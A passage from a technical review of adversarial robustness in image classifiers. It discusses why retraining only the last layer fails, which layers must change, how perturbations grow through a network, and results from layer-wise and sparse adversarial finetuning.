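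This example violates the independence assumption because the coefficients are sparse, which makes the rest of the input dependent on the one relevant direction. That direction is enough for clean accuracy, but a robust classifier has to use all $d$ patterns to determine which coefficients are really present.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that after standard training of a two-layer ReLU network, many hidden neurons have weights dominated by a single pattern $M_j$, plus tiny amounts of the others:

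$$w_i \approx \alpha_{ij}\, w^*_j M_j+\sum_{l\ne j}\beta_{il}\, w^*_l M_l$$

The sum is called a *dense mixture*. A clean input contains few patterns, so the mixture hardly responds to it. But an attacker who moves the input along $Mw^*$ changes all the patterns in the mixture together, and the network's robust accuracy falls almost to zero. The same perturbation works on any network trained this way, which would explain why attacks transfer between networks. Adversarial training removes most of the mixture and makes robust accuracy nearly perfect.

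Their output weights are also fixed, so they don't prove anything about retraining the head. A linear head could cancel the mixture only if other neurons contained it in different proportions to the useful patterns, as in the earlier example, where adding $x_1+10x_2$ and $x_1-10x_2$ cancels $x_2$. Lowering the weights of contaminated neurons would weaken the useful patterns along with the mixture.

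In their experiments on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised a ResNet-34's robust accuracy from 0% to over 42%, although most neurons' weights remained highly correlated with their values after standard training. Some of this similarity is unsurprising if adversarial training starts from the standard weights, as it does in their theory. Still, the result suggests that a backbone can have weights close to those of a robust one and yet be useless for training a robust head.

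They also prove that on the sparse data, no linear classifier, low-degree polynomial or neural tangent kernel of the network can reach meaningful robust accuracy at a perturbation budget the adversarially trained network withstands. The kernel is in effect a linear model on features fixed by the random initial weights. The limit holds however these models are trained, so adversarially training the head wouldn't help.

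### Random frozen features

A hidden layer with random weights is the simplest frozen backbone. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) derives an exact formula for the adversarial risk under ℓ2 attacks when only the last layer trains. The target is linear, $y=\beta\cdot x$ plus noise, where $x$ has $d$ independent Gaussian entries and $\beta$ has length 1. The formula holds in the limit where $d$, the number of features $N$ and the number of samples $n$ all grow in proportion. It closely matched simulations with $d=100$ and $n=300$.

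Adding features often made the head less robust to an attacker, even though the error without an attacker was lowest with infinitely many features. For ε = 0.1, no label noise and 100 samples per input dimension, the risk under attack rose with every increase in the number of features. For ε of 1 or more, the adversarially trained head was worse than always predicting zero, however many features it had.

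The zero head was available during training, and the training problem is convex, so the trained head must have done at least as well as zero on the training samples. It did worse than zero on new samples because it overfitted. There was also little to gain at such budgets, because even without label noise, no linear function of the input beats zero once ε exceeds about 1.25.

Like the multi-index theorem, this analysis assumes one relevant direction, independent noise in all the others, and an ℓ2 attacker, but its hidden neurons point in random directions instead of along $\beta$. A large enough random layer preserves the information about $\beta\cdot x$, but the head must separate it from all the other directions, and the number of samples this requires grows with $d$. Standard training helps in the multi-index setting by removing those other directions before the head is trained.

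### Do deep image classifiers meet the premises?

If the theorem's premises held, a new head would be about as robust as a fully adversarially trained network. But on CIFAR-10, full finetuning made Hua and colleagues' standard ViT much more robust, while a new head did not, so at least one of the premises probably fails badly.

Independence is the least realistic assumption. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, and Ilyas and colleagues' experiments indicate that robust and fragile features predict the same labels. We could restore independence by counting more directions as relevant until none of the remaining directions correlate with them. But the backbone would then have to recover every relevant direction, including those that add nothing to its clean accuracy. In the theorem's general form, the number of samples needed for a given precision also grows exponentially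 with the number of relevant directions.

The norm is easier to change. Hua and colleagues trained and attacked their heads in the ℓ∞ norm, which the theorem doesn't cover, so an ℓ2 version of their experiment would be a closer test. It would probably not give a very different result, because standard networks are also extremely fragile in ℓ2, and the theorems on merged neurons and dense mixtures both use ℓ2 attacks.

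Evidence is mixed on whether standard backbones recover the relevant directions. Last-layer retraining on the bird photographs shows that a network can learn useful features that its original head underuses. But feature-matching attacks can make one image's features resemble those of almost any other, which is what we'd expect if the backbone had merged or contaminated the robust directions.

Merging whole classes can't be the full explanation. A backbone trained on ImageNet must distinguish 1,000 classes, far more than CIFAR-10's ten, and its heads still fail. It might merge different kinds of object within each class, or parts of objects. Li, Pan and colleagues suggest that real networks average features in more complicated ways than their model does. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found that ResNet-18s trained from scratch on ten-class labels were more robust than ones trained on two-class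 labels. But ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already use ten-class labels, and their robust accuracy at the usual perturbation budgets is close to zero.

The theorem also relies on a very simple backbone, a single layer that takes weighted sums of the input and applies thresholds. A perturbation can move these weighted sums by no more than its own length. In a deep network, many layers can amplify a perturbation before it reaches the head, even if the final features are ideal on clean images.

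Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that no single layer of a deep network contains the whole low-dimensional projection, so they retrained every layer when they tried their recipe on MNIST with a small convolutional network. Ten epochs of standard training followed by ten of adversarial training gave 87.2% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, compared with 82% for eleven epochs of adversarial training alone. At a budget of 0.4, the figures were 75.3% and 69%. Standard features were a good starting point for adversarial training, but the experiment didn't test whether retraining only the last layer would have been enough.

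## Which layers have to change

Adversarially training a new last layer leaves standard image classifiers fragile, while adversarially training every layer makes them much more robust. Several groups have tried retraining part of a network and freezing the rest.

### Retraining the front or the back

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, divided two ResNets and two VGGs (an older convolutional design) into six modules each. They first trained the whole network, either normally or adversarially. They then picked a cut-off point, reset all the modules on one side of it to random weights, and retrained those modules the other way while the rest stayed frozen. On CIFAR-10 they trained against seven-step PGD at 8/255 and tested with 200 steps. The four conditions gave a consistent picture:

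- Adversarially retraining the early modules of a standard network made it robust, and the gains levelled off after the first three modules.
- Adversarially retraining only the late modules of a standard network did not make it robust.
- Normally retraining the first two modules of a robust network removed its robustness and barely changed its clean accuracy.
- Normally retraining the late modules of a robust network left it robust as long as enough early modules stayed frozen.

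The second condition is the closest to a robust linear probe, and it becomes one if the cut-off comes just before the last layer.

Siddiqui and Breuel also moved the cut-off one layer at a time in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The first layer brought the largest gain, and the gains flattened out after the first seven layers. They then retrained every possible combination of modules to check whether any worked better than a single cut-off. Median robust accuracy dropped whenever the early modules were not adversarially trained.

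Deeper layers become more important with larger images. The later modules mattered more on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with images 224 pixels wide, than on CIFAR-10. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest that this is because objects cover more pixels, so the network needs more layers before a single feature can respond to a whole object. On the full ImageNet, the middle modules were also dominant, perhaps because the early modules of a ResNet-50 contain few of its parameters. The ImageNet test was less thorough because it used only one network and one-step adversarial training at 4/255.

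They conclude that retraining only the early layers is both necessary and sufficient for robustness, but the ImageNet result and the figures from a similar experiment make it doubtful that this is sufficient.

### How much each part contributes

In *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022) ran the same four conditions on CIFAR-10, with 100-step PGD at 8/255. Their ResNet has one convolution, four stages of layers, and a linear head. After normal training, it scored 94.53% on clean images and 0.00% under attack. After adversarial training, it scored 84.01% and 48.38%. The table gives clean and robust accuracy, in percent, after partial retraining. "Front" means everything before the cut-off and "back" everything after it.

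| Cut-off | Standard network, back retrained adversarially | Standard network, front retrained adversarially | Robust network, back retrained normally | Robust network, front retrained normally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first convolution | 84.36 / 47.59 | 48.80 / 0.51 | 93.85 / 0.00 | 85.62 / 13.44 |
| After stage 1 | 83.02 / 43.10 | 16.98 / 13.58 | 92.03 / 1.43 | 89.39 / 0.21 |
| After stage 2 | 72.48 / 17.45 | 51.95 / 29.83 | 89.51 / 12.47 | 91.72 / 0.00 |
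| After stage 3 | 10 / 10 | 78.61 / 45.81 | 86.18 / 29.34 | 93.75 / 0.05 |
| Before the head | 10 / 10 | 83.27 / 49.08 | 84.90 / 45.05 | 94.04 / 0.00 |

The last entry in the first column, a robust linear probe, did no better than guessing, even though Bakiskan and colleagues did not fully freeze the backbone. They let its normalisation statistics adapt to the attacked images.

The entry to its right is the reverse experiment, in which the standard network's head stayed frozen and adversarial training changed all the layers before it. Robust accuracy reached 49.08%, as high as with adversarial training of the whole network, so the head did not have to change.

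The front also matters far more than its size suggests. With the cut-off after stage 2, it contains about 6% of the parameters, but retraining it gave 29.83% robust accuracy, compared with 17.45% from retraining the other 94%. Retraining just the first convolution of the robust network with normal training cut robust accuracy from 48.38% to 13.44%. Resetting that convolution and retraining it adversarially gave 46.81%, so the reset itself caused little of the drop.

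But the later stages matter too. Siddiqui and Breuel's gains had levelled off by the end of stage 2, while Bakiskan and colleagues' network was still almost 20 points short of full adversarial training. The two groups trained for different lengths of time (300 epochs against 80), and Siddiqui and Breuel seem to have kept the ImageNet version of the ResNet, which shrinks small images much sooner. Robust early layers also don't make the layers after them robust. Retraining everything after stage 2 without adversarial training left only 12.47% robust accuracy, while retraining just the head this way left 45.05%. This agrees with Shafahi and colleagues, who found that a robust network kept its robustness only if they retrained no more than its last few layers.

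Bakiskan and colleagues conclude that all layers contribute but early ones matter more. They rely mainly on adversarial loss, because accuracy stays near zero until much of the network is robust. When the later layers were retrained normally, the loss fell from 38.05 with no robust layers to 19.77 with the first convolution and stage 1 robust. However, smaller class scores alone could cause such a drop, so this is weak evidence of robustness. They also ran each experiment only once.

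Their first column also tests heads much more flexible than a linear one. Retraining everything after stage 2 includes the option of keeping stages 3 and 4 unchanged and retraining only the head, so if 17.45% were the best these layers could do, no new head could beat it. But it might not be the best, since this training problem isn't convex, and Ngnawé and colleagues found that adversarial finetuning can take many epochs to get started. The VGG collapsed at an even earlier freezing point. With the first four of its 13 convolutions frozen, the other nine learned nothing.

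### How a small disturbance grows

Both groups explain these failures in roughly the same way. The attack causes a small disturbance in the early layers, which grows as it passes through the network until the later layers can't classify the result.

Suppose that a unit in each layer outputs 1 if a certain pattern is in the image and 0 if it isn't. The attacker can shift this output by 0.02 in the first layer, and each further layer multiplies the shift by 2.5:

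$$0.02 \;\to\; 0.05 \;\to\; 0.125 \;\to\; 0.31 \;\to\; 0.78$$

In the fourth layer, the output is at least 0.69 with the pattern and at most 0.31 without it, so a threshold at 0.5 still gives the right answer. In the fifth layer, the output can be as low as 0.22 with the pattern and as high as 0.78 without it. An output of 0.5 could then occur in either case, and no later layer can recover the right answer from this unit alone.

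Early layers matter more because a threshold in any of the first four could remove the disturbance completely, while one in the fifth layer or later could not. Growth alone doesn't explain the difference, since halving the multiplier of any one layer halves the final shift.

To measure the growth in real networks, Bakiskan and colleagues compared the change in each layer's output $f_l$ with the size of the clean output:

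$$\frac{\|f_l(x+\delta)-f_l(x)\|_2}{\|f_l(x)\|_2}$$

This ratio grew strongly through the standard network, but its growth was limited in the robust one. The gap widened quickly in the early layers and more slowly after that.

In real networks, a disturbance grows less evenly from layer to layer than in the example. *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) bounds the growth by the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices, but the actual growth can be smaller because a disturbance needn't point in the worst direction at every layer. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) measured the growth in 12 combinations of datasets and models, and found that the largest jump between two layers often accounted for most of the total.

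Later layers can fail even when the early layers destroy no information. Bhagoji and colleagues' collision analysis treats a layer as perfectly robust if it maps different images to different outputs, because later layers could in principle undo whatever it did. Wang and Cullina (2026) point out in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer* that this attributes all loss of robustness to layers that reduce the number of dimensions. The intermediate features of convolutional networks usually have many more dimensions than the image, so collisions can't be used to assess these layers. Wang and Cullina therefore add a random linear projection to fewer dimensions after the layer they want to test. This measures how good the layer's features are for building a robust classifier, not just whether the information survives.

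### Where attacked images end up in feature space

Siddiqui and Breuel also compared the features of clean and attacked images directly. They took 100 feature vectors from each of 1,000 images after each of four ResNet-50 modules, and plotted them with t-SNE, a method that places similar points close together in two dimensions. In the standard network, the clean and attacked features had different distributions, and after the fourth module they hardly overlapped. In the adversarially trained network, the two distributions matched closely. Siddiqui and Breuel conclude that attacks on standard networks work by producing feature vectors that don't occur for clean images and that later layers can't classify consistently.

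The plots are weak evidence for this. t-SNE distorts distances, so it can turn a small but consistent difference into two separate clouds. Unusual features also aren't necessarily hard to classify. If attacked images always landed in a region of their own, retrained later layers could learn which parts of that region belong to which class. The failure of late retraining is better evidence, because the attacker in those experiments responds to the new layers. Sabour and colleagues' feature matching also shows that attacks don't need to produce unusual features.

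Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, give a more precise picture of the penultimate features. *Neural collapse* is a pattern that appears when training continues long after the network classifies every training image correctly. The features of each class shrink towards their average. Measured from the overall average, these class averages have equal lengths, and the angle θ between any two of them is as large as possible:

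$$\cos\theta = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

With ten classes, θ is about 96 degrees. The rows of $W$ line up with the class averages, so the head in effect picks the class with the nearest average.

In standard CIFAR-10 networks, PGD at 8/255 destroyed this pattern, while random noise of a similar size barely affected it. The attack moved the images' features from their own class average to roughly the direction of another class's average, which Su and colleagues call "cluster leaping". When they aimed each attack at the next class in a fixed order, every attack succeeded, and the average features of the attacked images pointed in nearly the same directions as those of the target classes, although their lengths varied.

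This leaves a new head with little useful information, as do the near-collisions from feature matching. The varying lengths might partly explain why t-SNE separates attacked images from clean ones. These results come from training images, though, and even clean test images don't collapse this way.

After adversarial training, the features of clean and attacked training images formed the same pattern, with somewhat more spread among the attacked ones. But networks can be robust without this pattern. The features of networks trained with TRADES never formed it, and were about ten times further from full collapse on Su and colleagues' measures.

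In the early layers of standard networks, clean and attacked images looked almost the same. Su and colleagues classified images by the nearest class average in an early layer and got about 40% of the attacked images right. The attacks targeted the complete network, so this figure doesn't measure robust accuracy. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan directly attacked a head on any one layer, its accuracy fell to zero. The 40% fits the growth explanation, since the disturbance would still be small at that depth.

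### Changing the function without changing most of the weights

For the standard networks and perturbation budgets tested so far, the backbone has to compute a different function, but most of its weights can stay the same. In Bakiskan and colleagues' ResNet, adversarially retraining only the layers before stage 4 gave 45.81% robust accuracy and left about three quarters of the parameters frozen. Low-rank updates made Hua and colleagues' standard ViT almost as robust on CIFAR-10 as full finetuning did. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that low-rank updates also make CLIP more robust with only a few training images per class.

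In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) needed to train even fewer weights. They adversarially trained a standard network for one epoch, recorded the size of each weight's gradient, and restricted further adversarial training to the weights with the largest gradients. They chose these weights only from the attention and feed-forward layers, so the head seems to have stayed frozen. The table shows their results for a ViT-B on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in percent.

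| Weights trained | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.26 | 0.00 |
| Low-rank updates | 79.51 | 38.63 |
| Top 1% by gradient | 81.51 | 40.82 |
| Top 5% by gradient | 82.55 | 41.61 |
| All | 85.04 | 41.16 |

Robust accuracy depends on which weights are trained. Under 20-step PGD, training the 5% with the largest adversarial gradients gave 44.41%, while training a random 5% gave 11.92%, barely above the accuracy of always predicting the same class. Choosing weights by their gradients on clean images gave 25.36%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, low-rank updates reached only 4.89% under AutoAttack, compared with 14.34% for training the selected weights and 14.92% for full finetuning.

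These weights can come from any depth, so the experiment doesn't test whether the early layers are the ones that matter. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT* (2024) also chooses layers regardless of depth, training those that score highest on a "criticality index". However, *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (2019) injected adversarial noise into the hidden layers of a VGG-16 during training, and found that the early layers mattered more for robustness than the deep ones.

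Comparing the weights of standard and robust networks is a less reliable way to find the important layers. *Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (2022) found the largest differences in the first convolution and in the deepest layers. The first convolution of robust networks contains filters that can partly remove perturbations, which fits the retraining results. Bakiskan and colleagues' network became robust with its standard stage 4 still in place, so the deepest layers may differ mostly because they adapted to new inputs.

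DiffPure leaves every weight of the classifier unchanged, but it denoises the image first, so the head receives a different function of the original image. Siddiqui and Breuel compare such a denoiser to the early layers of a network because it removes the perturbation before the frozen layers can amplify it.
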